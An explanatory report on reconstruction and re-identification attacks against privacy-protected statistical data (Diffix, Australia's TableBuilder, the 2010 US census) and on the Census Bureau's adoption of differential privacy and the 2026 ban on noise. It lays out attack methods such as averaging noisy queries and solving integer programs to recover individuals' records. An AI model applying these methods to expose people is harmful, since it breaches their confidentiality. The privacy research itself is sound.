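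In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) selected about half of the clients with a single condition. They multiplied each client number by a small prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and included the client if a chosen decimal digit was below 5. For client 2744, doubling the number and raising it to the power 0.7 gives about 414.562, whose third decimal is 2, so the query includes that client. The digits vary enough between clients for the attack to work, though they are not really random. Changing the prime, the power and the digit produced thousands of different subsets.

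Aircloak had offered prizes for such attacks and gave researchers access to a real table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. Cohen and Nissim knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. They attacked four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, using 3,500 queries on each. They classified all 455 loans correctly, even though the noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4.

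The researchers had used more queries than they needed. In their simulations with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds. More noise would have protected the records somewhat, since average accuracy with 2,550 queries fell below 95% once the standard deviation reached 7. The simulations also suggested that attackers might not need a list of client numbers. In a range of 100 possible numbers, 12 of which belonged to clients, the method found 11 of the 12 and made no false identifications.

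Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban, according to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*. In a database of taxi rides, they used the latitude of the pickup point as a source of near-random digits. Diffix did not treat this column as identifying, because many rides had a latitude of zero. The three researchers worked out whether passengers had paid by cash or card with more than 95% accuracy. They also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in full by attacking one digit at a time.

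Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. *Diffix Elm* (2022), on a later version of the system, still lists a reconstruction attack that picks out people by characters in a text column. The attack works only if the attacker knows everyone's identifiers and those identifiers contain many random characters. Each repair blocked one way of choosing groups, but the basic weakness remained as long as analysts could get enough accurate answers about sufficiently varied groups.

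### An attack on Australia's census tool

TableBuilder, an online tool of the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), lets users build their own tables from census data. It adds a small random error within fixed limits to each count and replaces very small counts with zero. If two questions cover exactly the same people, both answers get the same error, so rewording a question doesn't help an attacker. Users also can't ask about arbitrary subsets of people, and Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, used averaging because they saw no clear way to apply Dinur and Nissim's method.

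Suppose the errors range from −2 to 2 and an attacker wants the exact total population of nine suburbs. The attacker splits them into two groups, asks for each group's population and adds the answers. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent, and the sum is typically off by about 2. But there are 255 ways to split nine suburbs into two groups, and each split has the same true total but different errors. Averaging the sums from 200 splits reduces the typical error to about 0.14, and rounding then almost always gives the exact total. The attacker repeats the procedure with a tenth suburb included and subtracts the first total from the second to get that suburb's exact population, even if TableBuilder reports that population as zero because it is very small.

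Asghar and Kaafar tested this on artificial data, through an interface to the algorithm that TableBuilder uses. They recovered all 107 counts in one column exactly, using 400 queries per count, about 43,000 in total. Six of these were small counts that the algorithm had hidden, and the attack distinguished them from 56 genuine zeros. Even 100 queries per count usually gave the right answer. In a second test, on real ages from the 1994 United States census, they widened the range of errors to between −5 and 5 and still recovered more than 93% of the counts with 500 queries each.

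Keeping the limit on the errors secret would not have helped much. When the limit was 5, Asghar and Kaafar could work it out with more than 95% probability from 200 queries, by comparing the reported numbers of men and women in various groups with the reported totals. The rule about repeated errors could also reveal that a very small group isn't empty. If adding the group to a larger one changes the reported count, it must contain someone, because adding an empty group would have left both the people and the error unchanged.

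Asghar and Kaafar showed that the errors must grow with the square root of the number of queries to stop the averaging attack. An agency that keeps the errors fixed would have to limit the number of queries instead, and they thought any safe limit would be too low for ordinary users. Looking for suspicious patterns isn't a reliable alternative, because attackers can mix their queries with harmless ones, and detecting a malicious set of queries is NP-hard in general.

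In March 2019, the bureau's *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (ABS, 2019) called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". The bureau told iTnews, in *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, that it had reduced the detail available in some versions of the tool, tightened the terms of use and begun checking the logs regularly. It also said it had no evidence of harm to anyone's privacy. In April, *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019) added that the bureau had not told the researchers about all of its protections.

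Asghar and Kaafar avoided attacking the real census data for ethical reasons, so their experiments can't show whether those other protections would have stopped them. The experiments do show that the added errors alone would not have stopped them, so much of the protection depends on the bureau's control over who may use TableBuilder and how many questions they may ask.

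## How the 2010 United States census was reconstructed from its tables

The United States Census Bureau has no such control over its main tables, because anyone can download them. From the 2010 census it published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Many of these describe a single census block, the smallest area on the Bureau's maps, and some blocks have only one resident. Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked or had worked for the Bureau, tested whether the tables revealed the confidential records. The final version of their study appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025. The attackers of Diffix and TableBuilder chose their own questions, but an attacker of the census tables had only the answers the Bureau had already published, as the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* points out.

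The Bureau released the 2010 census as a public sample of individual records and as tables of totals. The sample covered 10% of the population, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people and showed no demographic category with fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. The Bureau set no minimum population for the tables because it assumed that totals are safer to release than records.

The main protection for both was swapping. The Bureau chose some households, favouring those in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique in the block, and exchanged their locations with those of households that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. It computed the tables from this swapped file, so an attacker could at best reconstruct the swapped file, not the original responses.

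### Solving for the records

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age and race, and whether they were Hispanic. Eighteen of the 34 count people by block, and the other 16 by tract, a larger area made up of blocks. The block tables give ages in single years up to 21 and mostly in groups of two to five years after that. The tract tables give ages in single years up to 99.

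The method starts from a list of every kind of person who could live in a block, such as 22-year-old Asian Hispanic women. The number of people of each kind is an unknown, and each published total is an equation that some of these unknowns must satisfy:

*Ax* = *c*, where every entry of *x* is a whole number, zero or more

Here *x* lists the unknown numbers, *c* lists the published totals, and the matrix *A* specifies which unknowns go into which total. A problem of this form is called an integer program, and commercial software can solve it. There are more unknowns than equations, so ordinary algebra would leave many possible answers. But the unknowns can't be negative, so if a published total is zero, every unknown in it must be zero. Small blocks have many zero totals, which often leaves only one possible answer.

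Some blocks can be reconstructed with pencil and paper. In *Escalation of Commitment*, a paper critical of the Bureau, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) work through part of a real block in New York County. It had 474 residents, of whom 50 were women aged 22 to 24.

| Published total | Number |
|---|---|
| White women aged 22–24 | 44 |
| Asian women aged 22–24 | 5 |
| Women aged 22–24 of "other" race | 1 |
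| White women aged 22–24 who are not Hispanic | 43 |
| Hispanic women aged 22–24, of any race | 2 |
| Asian residents of any age | 80 |
| Asian residents of any age who are not Hispanic | 80 |

Subtracting 43 from 44 leaves one Hispanic White woman. None of the block's Asian residents is Hispanic, so the second Hispanic woman must be the woman of "other" race, not one of the five Asian women. An attacker can now write out all 50 records, each with a sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

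### How an outsider can know that the answer is right

The Bureau computed its totals from the swapped file, so the swapped file must satisfy all the equations. If only one set of records satisfies them, that set must match the swapped file on the five reconstructed facts, and an outsider can prove that the reconstruction is correct without seeing any secret data.

To find out how often this happens, Abowd and colleagues used a second integer program. It starts from one reconstruction and searches for another that fits the same tables but differs from the first as much as possible. They call the size of this difference the solution variability:

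solution variability = 100 × (sum of the differences in all the counts) / (2 × number of residents)

The formula divides by two because changing one person's record lowers one count and raises another. It ignores the order of the records.

If the tables for the New York block had not shown that its Asian residents were all non-Hispanic, the second Hispanic woman could have been one of the five Asian women, in which case the woman of "other" race would not be Hispanic. These two solutions would differ by one in each of four counts, so the solution variability for the 50 women would be 100 × 4/100, or 4%. An attacker would know that at least 48 of the 50 records were right.

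Abowd and colleagues found a solution variability of zero in 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks had 97 million residents, just under a third of the population, because most of them were small:

| Residents in the block | Total population (millions) | Share living in blocks with zero solution variability | Share who are the only resident of their sex and age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.3% | 81.7% |
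| 10–49 | 67.6 | 71.6% | 50.3% |
| 50–99 | 69.1 | 31.1% | 26.9% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 500 or more | 41.1 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Nationally, the solution variability of Abowd and colleagues' reconstruction was about 10%. Two other reconstructions could each differ from it by that much in opposite directions, and so differ from each other by up to twice as much. An attacker's reconstruction could therefore get at most 20.1% of records wrong, whatever software produced it. Those records could be wrong only about race or ethnicity, because the block tables completely fix the block, sex and age group. The true limit may be lower, because Abowd and colleagues relaxed some of the constraints to make the calculation manageable for 6.2 million blocks.

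An earlier version of the experiment left out two tables that counted each block's residents by race, one for everybody and one for adults. In that version, solution variability was zero in 65% of blocks, which had 82.9 million residents. Adding the two tables raised the share of blocks to 70% and made the records of another 14.3 million people certain. The experiment used 18 of the 177 tables the Bureau had published at block level, and any further table could only have narrowed the possibilities.

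The Bureau's researchers could also check their results against the confidential files. When ages were grouped, 95.2% of the reconstructed records matched a record in the swapped file, and 91.9% matched an original response. When exact ages had to match, the figures fell to 48.5% and 46.6%, because the tables often don't determine exact ages for people over 21.

### Putting names to the records

A reconstructed record can show that a 21-year-old Hispanic White man lives on a particular block, but it doesn't include his name. Finding out who he is takes a further step, called re-identification, which requires a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker looks up the block for each address, finds a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and copies its race and ethnicity to the named person.

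Abowd and colleagues tried this with two lists. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable records matched the census on a person's block, sex and age group. The other list, which represented an attacker with excellent information, came from the census itself. It contained the identity, block, sex and age of 276 million people, but not their race or ethnicity.

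With the commercial list, the attack gave the correct race and ethnicity for 68 million people. Abowd and colleagues consider national figures like this hard to interpret, because many of these answers could have been guessed correctly from the make-up of the person's neighbourhood. In Montana, for example, guessing that every resident was White and not Hispanic would have been correct for 87.8% of them.

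The analysis therefore focused on blocks where only one set of records fit the published tables. In those blocks, 3.4 million people were the only resident of their sex and age group and had a race and ethnicity that differed from the block's most common combination. An attacker who already knew their names, addresses, sexes and ages could link 2.4 million of them to a reconstructed record, and 95% of those records had the right race and ethnicity. The remaining errors came from swapping.

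Abowd and colleagues judge whether an inference breaches a person's confidentiality by asking what an attacker could have inferred if that person had never taken part. They call this leave-one-out reasoning and give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer then raises premiums for all smokers, including a participant called Charlie. The study would have reached the same conclusion without Charlie, so it did not breach his confidentiality. But if the insurer finds Charlie's record in the published data and learns that he has lung cancer, the study did breach it.

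They apply the same reasoning to an imaginary block of 20 men. Nineteen of them are 20 years old, including 12 who are White and not Hispanic. The other is 21 and the block's only Hispanic White resident. Leaving out one of the 12 would barely affect what an attacker could infer about him. If the 21-year-old were left out, the attacker's chance of correctly inferring his race and ethnicity would fall from 100% to zero.

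A full test would mean repeating the attack for each person, with only that person deleted and every table recomputed. Abowd and colleagues instead compared the attack with two simple guessing strategies: always choosing the block's most common race and ethnicity, and choosing at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's population. The first strategy is always wrong for the 3.4 million people, because they are defined as those whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common in their block.

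### Whether chance could explain the matches

The best-known objections predate this analysis and respond to an earlier description of the experiment, which Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, submitted to a court in 2021. He reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared this figure with random guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and drew random combinations of age and sex. In 52.6% of cases, somebody in the block had that combination. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in a block is right 77.8% of the time, so they estimated that chance would produce a full match for 40.9% of records. They also noticed that the Bureau's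 match rate was about three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. This is the pattern expected from chance matches, since a working reconstruction should do best in small blocks.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this method overcounts chance matches. Suppose a block has only one 30-year-old man, and ten random guesses for that block are all "male, 30". Ruggles and Van Riper would count ten matches, although nine of the guesses describe nobody. Abowd and colleagues match each real person at most once, so they would count one.

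The choice of exact age matters even more. Ruggles and Van Riper acknowledge that anyone can rearrange the published tables to get each resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity "with near-perfect accuracy". They attribute the low match rate in small blocks mainly to the difficulty of guessing an exact age within a five-year group. They were right that the reconstruction of exact ages was weak, but this doesn't count against the reconstruction of race and ethnicity. Chance can't explain the results for the 97 million people in blocks with zero solution variability, where only one set of records fits the tables. An attacker can also identify these blocks, although Ruggles and Van Riper had argued that an intruder couldn't tell which inferences were true.

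### Whether a correct inference is an attack

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, accepts that the attacker can infer people's race and ethnicity but denies that this shows a failure of privacy. According to the 2021 description, the attack was right 75% of the time for the 85% of people it could link. Francis instead assumed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. This guess was also right 75% of the time, but it covered 98% of people and required only their addresses. For 11% of people it was almost always right, because everyone in many blocks has the same race and ethnicity.

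Francis obtained these results from a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with the new method it planned for 2020. If correct inferences about race were privacy violations, the new method would have failed too. Francis concludes instead that such inferences are what census data is for, and cites the Bureau's statement that it permits inferences from statistics about groups. On this view, the Bureau measured the wrong thing. Rebuilding records isn't harmful in itself either. For example, anyone who knows how many men and women a table contains can rebuild a column that lists only each person's sex.

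This is a strong argument against treating the attack's average success rate as a measure of harm, and Abowd and colleagues now agree that majority guesses don't breach confidentality. But the averages don't show how the two methods differ for people in the minority in their block. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, the majority guess is right for 90% of people and always wrong about the Asian resident. The reconstruction can be right about that person too, if their sex and age group are unique in the block. Francis's method can't reproduce the attack's result for the 2.4 million people it linked, because all of them belong to a minority in their block.

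### Random links and circular confirmation

Muralidhar and Ruggles criticize every stage of the experiment. They argue first that the reconstruction needed no advanced methods. By their count, simple table look-ups like the one for the New York block are enough for more than 90% of the population. The Bureau had justified its change of methods by pointing to advances in technology since 2010. Muralidhar and Ruggles think the Bureau probably knew about such an easy reconstruction when it published the tables, and they suggest that it had judged the risk to individuals very small. Their argument weakens the Bureau's explanation for changing its methods, but it also makes the tables look less safe, since an attacker would need even less skill.

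Their second objection concerns the links to named people. If a block has ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24, an attacker can't tell which record belongs to which woman and has to assign them at random. The Bureau counted all ten as possible re-identifications, which is how it reached a rate of 97% when it used the list taken from the census. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique in their block by sex and age group, so most of the links must have been random. Abowd and colleagues' figures are higher, but still less than half of 97%. They report 44% for exact ages, and the shares they give for blocks of different sizes imply about 23% for their 38 age groups.

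Third, Muralidhar and Ruggles call the confirmation step circular. The Bureau confirmed a link by checking that the personal identifier, race and ethnicity all agreed with the census. But the identifier came from the attacker's list, not from the reconstruction. A match therefore shows only that the list was right about the person living in the block, which the attacker believed from the start. All ten women would pass the check even though the attacker had paired them with records at random.

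These two objections seem right about the national totals. They are much weaker against the analysis of unique people, because someone who is the only resident of their sex and age group can't be confused with a neighbour. In that case the attacker learns the person's race and ethnicity from the reconstruction, not their identity, so checking the reconstruction against the census does test what the attacker has learned.

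### Points still in dispute

The two sides disagree about how much protection swapping gives. Muralidhar and Ruggles stress that an attacker can only reconstruct the swapped file, in which the Bureau had disguised the most vulnerable households, and that nobody has documented a re-identification from the published tables. Abowd and colleagues found that in blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of records in the swapped file matched the original responses, so even a provably unique reconstruction leaves an attacker with some doubt about any one person. Abowd and colleagues reply that links to the unique minority residents were still right 95% of the time, and that malicious users don't announce what they have found.

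The two sides also disagree about which population to use when judging the attack. The 3.4 million people make up about 1% of the country, so the attack can look unremarkable on average and still expose them. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would bother to carry it out, because the census collects little sensitive information and much of what it collects is available from public sources such as voter registers. Abowd and colleagues respond that commercial databases often lack information about children, and that some people, such as tenants in an overcrowded flat, have reason to hide who lives with them. They add that the law forbids the Bureau to publish data that would let anyone identify an individual's response, even if the same information is available elsewhere.

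Household relationships would be more revealing than race, but it is unclear whether an attacker could reconstruct them. Abowd and colleagues say that adding them to the reconstruction would be straightforward and list the tables an attacker would use, but they did not try it. Muralidhar and Ruggles expect that many different reconstructions would usually fit the tables, because the tables give less detail on relationships than on race.

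The experiment also does not show how well a real attacker would have done in 2010. The commercial list was wrong or out of date for most people, and the more accurate list came from inside the Bureau. Abowd and colleagues note that the Bureau had not bought every database on sale in 2010, and that outside data was much more accurate by 2020.

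## Why the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy and was then told to stop

The Bureau chose differential privacy before it finished the experiment. In autumn 2017 it told its scientific advisers that it planned to use the method to protect the 2020 census, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an outside review. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result, and the Bureau achieved it by adding random noise to its counts. The Bureau expected to add noise again in 2030, but in June 2026 its parent department, the Department of Commerce, told it to stop.

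### One noisy count

The definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure *M* turns a dataset into published results. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) · P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

When ε is small, the published results would have been almost as likely if the person had given different answers. δ allows for rare exceptions, and agencies typically set it below one divided by the number of records, according to the technical account of the Bureau's method, *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022).

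Suppose Ana is one of seven Hispanic residents on her block. If her record said she wasn't Hispanic, the count would be six. Before publishing the count, the Bureau adds a random whole number, which is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 7 | Probability if the true count is 6 |
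|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Each result is exactly twice as likely under one true count as under the other, so exp(ε) = 2, ε is about 0.69, and δ is zero. If an attacker knows everyone else's answers and considers Ana equally likely to be Hispanic or not, then after seeing a published count of 8 the attacker should put the chance that she is Hispanic at two in three, which is the highest any result could make it.

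The published count is off by 1.3 people on average, which matters on a block with seven Hispanic residents but would go unnoticed in a city with 70,000.

### How the loss adds up

If the Bureau publishes a second count that includes Ana, with fresh noise of the same kind, the two results together can be 2 × 2 = 4 times as likely under one version of her record as under the other, so the attacker's confidence can reach 80%. After ten such counts, the factor can reach 1,024 and the confidence 99.9%.

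The values of ε add up as these factors multiply, so ten counts have a total ε of 6.9. This rule, called composition, lets an agency set a privacy budget, a limit on the total loss from everything it publishes from one dataset, and divide it among its tables. To publish all ten counts with the same total loss as one, the Bureau would have to give each a tenth of the ε it would give a single count, and the average error would rise from 1.3 people to about 14.

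Other kinds of noise make better use of the budget. The 2020 system used noise with a bell-shaped distribution and measured the loss with a related quantity, ρ. For a count that one person can change by at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of σ costs

ρ = 1/(2σ²)

The values of ρ also add up, but because σ is squared, publishing ten counts on a fixed budget requires only about 3.2 times as much noise in each, not ten times. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues report that accuracy improved substantially when the Bureau switched to this noise.

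The guarantee also holds however long an attacker runs integer programs on the published tables, because no calculation can increase the privacy loss without further access to the confidential records.

### What was wrong with the older methods

Until 1990 the Bureau relied mainly on suppression, or leaving figures out. In 1970, for example, it withheld tables covering fewer than five households, as Abowd and Hawes (2022) recount in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*. Users complained about the missing figures, and the Bureau concluded that suppression didn't protect people well enough, so it turned to swapping, which is a form of noise.

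Suppression fails when an attacker knows something the agency didn't expect. Suppose an agency publishes that a county has 20 bakers and that 11 are in one of its three towns, but hides the figures for the other two. Readers can work out that those two towns have nine bakers between them, and anyone who knows that one has four can tell that the other has five. The missing fact may come from another agency or become public years later. Differential privacy limits how much the published results can add to an attacker's knowledge, so the agency doesn't have to guess what the attacker already knows.

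The Bureau couldn't reveal the details of its swapping method without weakening the protection, so users couldn't calculate how much error swapping had introduced. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish its code and the amount of noise, and needs to hide only the random numbers. Swapping also gives no reliable measure of how privacy risk grows as the Bureau publishes more tables.

The Bureau asked JASON, a group of scientific advisers, to check its reasoning, and in *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* JASON judged the Bureau's analysis of the weakness scientifically valid. The National Academies supported the aim of stronger protection but criticized how the Bureau pursued it. Nobody outside the Bureau had been pressing for a new method. The Bureau adopted one late in its planning, without having tried it on a census, and had no backup plan.

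### From noisy counts to consistent tables

The 2020 system, called the TopDown Algorithm, first counted people with various characteristics in areas ranging from the whole country to single blocks. It then added noise to these counts, with less noise where the Bureau had allotted more of the privacy-loss budget.

In the noisy counts, a block might have −2 residents, or the tracts in a county might add up to more people than the county. The system therefore replaced these counts with whole numbers that were close to them, were never negative, and added up correctly. It then converted the new counts into artificial records, one for each person and each housing unit, and the Bureau computed its tables from those records.

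The Bureau kept a few totals exact: the population of each state and the numbers of housing units and group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes, in each block. In 2010 it had also kept each block's total and adult populations exact. As late as 2017 it planned to do so again, but it dropped the plan because exact totals made privacy harder to protect.

Making the numbers consistent can bias them. Many blocks, for example, have no Asian residents. If the noise turns some of these zeros into negative numbers, the system has to raise them to at least zero, but it can leave some of the positive errors in place, so counts that should be zero tend to rise. Since the totals for larger areas are much more accurate, the system has to subtract the extra people from places with larger counts.

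### What the budget promised

The Bureau set ρ at 2.63 for the redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts. The formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) converts this into an ε of about 18 when δ is one in ten billion. Apart from the small allowance δ, a result could be up to 80 million times as likely under one version of a person's record as under another, which sounds like no protection.

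Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture. With bell-shaped noise, the limit can be expressed more informatively as an attacker's chance of guessing a record correctly. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's record and has narrowed Ana's down to two equally likely possibilities. Using all the noisy counts, the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ), or about 2.3, standard deviations apart. The best possible guess is right about 87% of the time, compared with 50% without the data. The noise does limit what the attacker can learn, but only weakly. This limit also excludes whatever the exact totals reveal, and the more detailed tables that the Bureau published in 2023 added to the privacy loss.

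The Bureau's policy committee generally set the privacy-loss budget by specifying how accurate the data had to be and then keeping the loss as small as that allowed. The privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), accepts that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data useful, not to provide "rock-solid provable guarantees". *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of redistricting, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood.

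Others question how much the change of method mattered. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A refreshment stirred, not shaken*, use one differential privacy framework to analyse both the 2020 system and a form of swapping similar to the 2010 method. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) asks whether the Bureau's official adoption of differential privacy transformed the protection of the census. If swapping can also fit the definition, the label "differentially private" alone doesn't show how safe a release is, and the privacy budget, the totals published exactly and tests against real attacks matter more.

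### A test against swapping and suppression

Abowd and colleagues ran such a test in their reconstruction study. They protected the 2010 census data again with the 2020 system, at the settings the Bureau had chosen for its detailed tables, and with two versions of swapping, one that moved 5% of housing units and one that moved 50%. Then they repeated the attack. The last two columns of the table cover the same 3.4 million vulnerable minority residents as in the original experiment, attacked with the more accurate of the two lists.

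| Protection | Reconstructed records that match an original response | Vulnerable residents linked to a record | Links with the right race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 2.4 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of housing units | 91.1% | 3.2 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of housing units | 62.6% | 2.0 million | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 0.7 million | 21.8% |

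Under the 2020 system, the number of vulnerable residents whose race and ethnicity the attacker inferred correctly fell from 2.3 million to 147,000. The attack did little better than guessing in proportion to each block's racial and ethnic make-up, which would have been right for 20.2% of the vulnerable residents the attacker could link. Swapping half of all housing units protected vulnerable residents much less than the 2020 system did and made most statistics far less accurate.

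Under the suppression rules from 1980, the Bureau would have had to withhold up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables, and states couldn't have drawn districts of equal population from what remained. The published totals might still have revealed some of the withheld figures, because the rules didn't require the Bureau to hide additional cells to prevent this.

This is good evidence that the 2020 system resisted the attack that had defeated its predecessor. But people who worked or had worked for the Bureau designed both the system and the test, and a stronger attack might do better. They also assumed that the Bureau had to publish detailed tables for every block, and did not test coarsening, such as publishing the same tables only for larger areas.

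### Errors that users could see

In the same test, only 8% of the records from the 2020 system matched an original response in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with 76% in blocks with at least 1,000. The system protected people most in the smallest blocks, where the risk was highest, but it also made the data for those blocks the least reliable.

The system added noise to the counts of people and of housing separately and had no way to make the two agree, which produced some obvious errors. The National Academies describe areas averaging less than one person per household, blocks with people but only vacant housing, and blocks with occupied housing but no people. Local officials objected that a census without exact local populations was hardly a census. In a 2022 letter, state demographers also complained of signs of bias between rural and urban areas and between more and less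 diverse ones.

The Census Bureau also published less data for 2020 than for 2010, and took longer to publish it. The main file of detailed tables had 36 block-level tables, down from 73 in the equivalent 2010 file. It came out in May 2023, more than three years after census day, while the 2010 file took less than a year and a half. The pandemic delayed the first 2020 results, but the National Academies attribute this file's delay mainly to the late change in method.

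The evidence on redistricting is mixed. Abowd and colleagues cite two studies that found the new data suitable for drawing districts, while the National Academies cite another that found inaccuracies. Both findings could be right because a district contains many blocks and random errors partly cancel across them, but errors that mostly go in one direction don't cancel, so complaints about bias are more serious than those about odd figures for single blocks.

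Swapping had also introduced errors, but users couldn't see how large they were. Desfontaines argues that the 2020 data were less accurate than the 2010 data, and that the Bureau's openness also made the errors impossible to ignore.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26) took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and declares that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, combining groups or giving ranges. They may suppress figures only when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would make a product largely useless. The order doesn't override the law that protects individual responses.

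The order names accurate and objective information as the Department's primary aim but doesn't explain why noise is incompatible with it. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (August 2026) refers to concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At a statisticians' conference that month, the Bureau's leaders added that noise is hard to explain to users. They presented the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy choice, in which accuracy now came first. They also argued that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression and allow for them, according to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. But they offered anecdotes and no systematic research to support their case, as Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) note in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

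The ban covers much more than differential privacy. The Bureau's review board, which clears publications, also counts swapping as noise, along with artificial data used as a product's final protection. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes ten possible ways to protect block populations in 2030, which the Bureau had listed before the order. Three of them were kinds of swapping, which the order now excludes.

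The board allows random rounding for some products, though not for the 2030 census. This method might round a count of 12 to 10 with probability 3/5 and to 15 with probability 2/5. The board permits it because it leaves the underlying records unchanged. But adding noise to a finished count would also leave them unchanged, so it is hard to find a technical reason for allowing one and banning the other.

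### Whether coarsening can replace noise

Critics reply that the order will reduce privacy, the usefulness of the data, or both. Dwork and colleagues point out that the agencies adopted noise because coarsening and suppression had failed for detailed data. Their example of the two breweries showed how coarsened totals can reveal a single firm's staff. The Bureau has used noise in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002 and in its commuting maps since 2008.

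Ordinary rounding can expose Ana even though it adds about as much error as the noise in her example. Rounding to the nearest five causes an average error of 1.2 people if the last digits of the counts are evenly spread. But 12 becomes 10 and 13 becomes 15, so an attacker who knows of twelve other Hispanic residents can tell from the published figure whether Ana is the thirteenth. The probability of publishing 15 is 1 if she is and 0 if she isn't. When δ is zero, differential privacy doesn't allow such a difference at any value of ε, however large. Rounding would hide her if the count including her were 11 or 12, but the agency can't rely on that for every person in every table.

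An agency can make rounded data safer by publishing fewer tables or combining small places. Quinterno (2026) argues in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that this mainly burdens small communities. In North Carolina, 59% of incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. When an agency hides one figure, it also has to hide others so that readers can't calculate the missing one. The Association of Public Data Users makes a similar case in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), and adds that modern methods often give more accurate results than rounding.

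Some critics also suspect a political motive. Dwork and colleagues quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status from the census. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. This evidence shows what some supporters hope to gain from the order, but not why the Department issued it. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said its interpretation of the confidentiality law had not changed and that the law still forbids publishing data that others could use to reconstruct and identify responses.

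If the Bureau keeps to that interpretation, its data will be less useful. "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable," said Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the conference session, according to Hart.

### What has changed so far

The order applies only to new publications, and the Bureau's leaders said that it would not end any of them. Its effects vary widely:

| Product | Position by September 2026 |
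|---|---|
| American Community Survey, one-year data for 2025 | Postponed indefinitely |
| American Community Survey, five-year data | Gradual change; the first edition entirely without noise will be the one for 2029 |
| 2030 census | Plans under revision; trial data due in mid-2027 |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Employment data based on state records | Noise continues until the Bureau renegotiates agreements with about 12 states |
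| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already relied on suppression |

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, part of the employment data in the table, may be the worst affected. Georgetown CCF's *Change to census data processing methods threatens health policy research* (2026) reports that in the Bureau's own simulation, other methods would allow the Bureau to release only about 10% of the data it now publishes.

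The redistricting tables for 2030 will probably contain less detail too. Officials warned that the last tables without noise were from 1980, and that those had less information about race, no counts of adults, and block figures only for some areas. The comparison with 1980 may be too pessimistic, since Abowd and Hawes report that the swapping introduced in 1990 did not change that year's redistricting tables. But in 1990 the Bureau did not have to protect its data against today's software and commercial databases.

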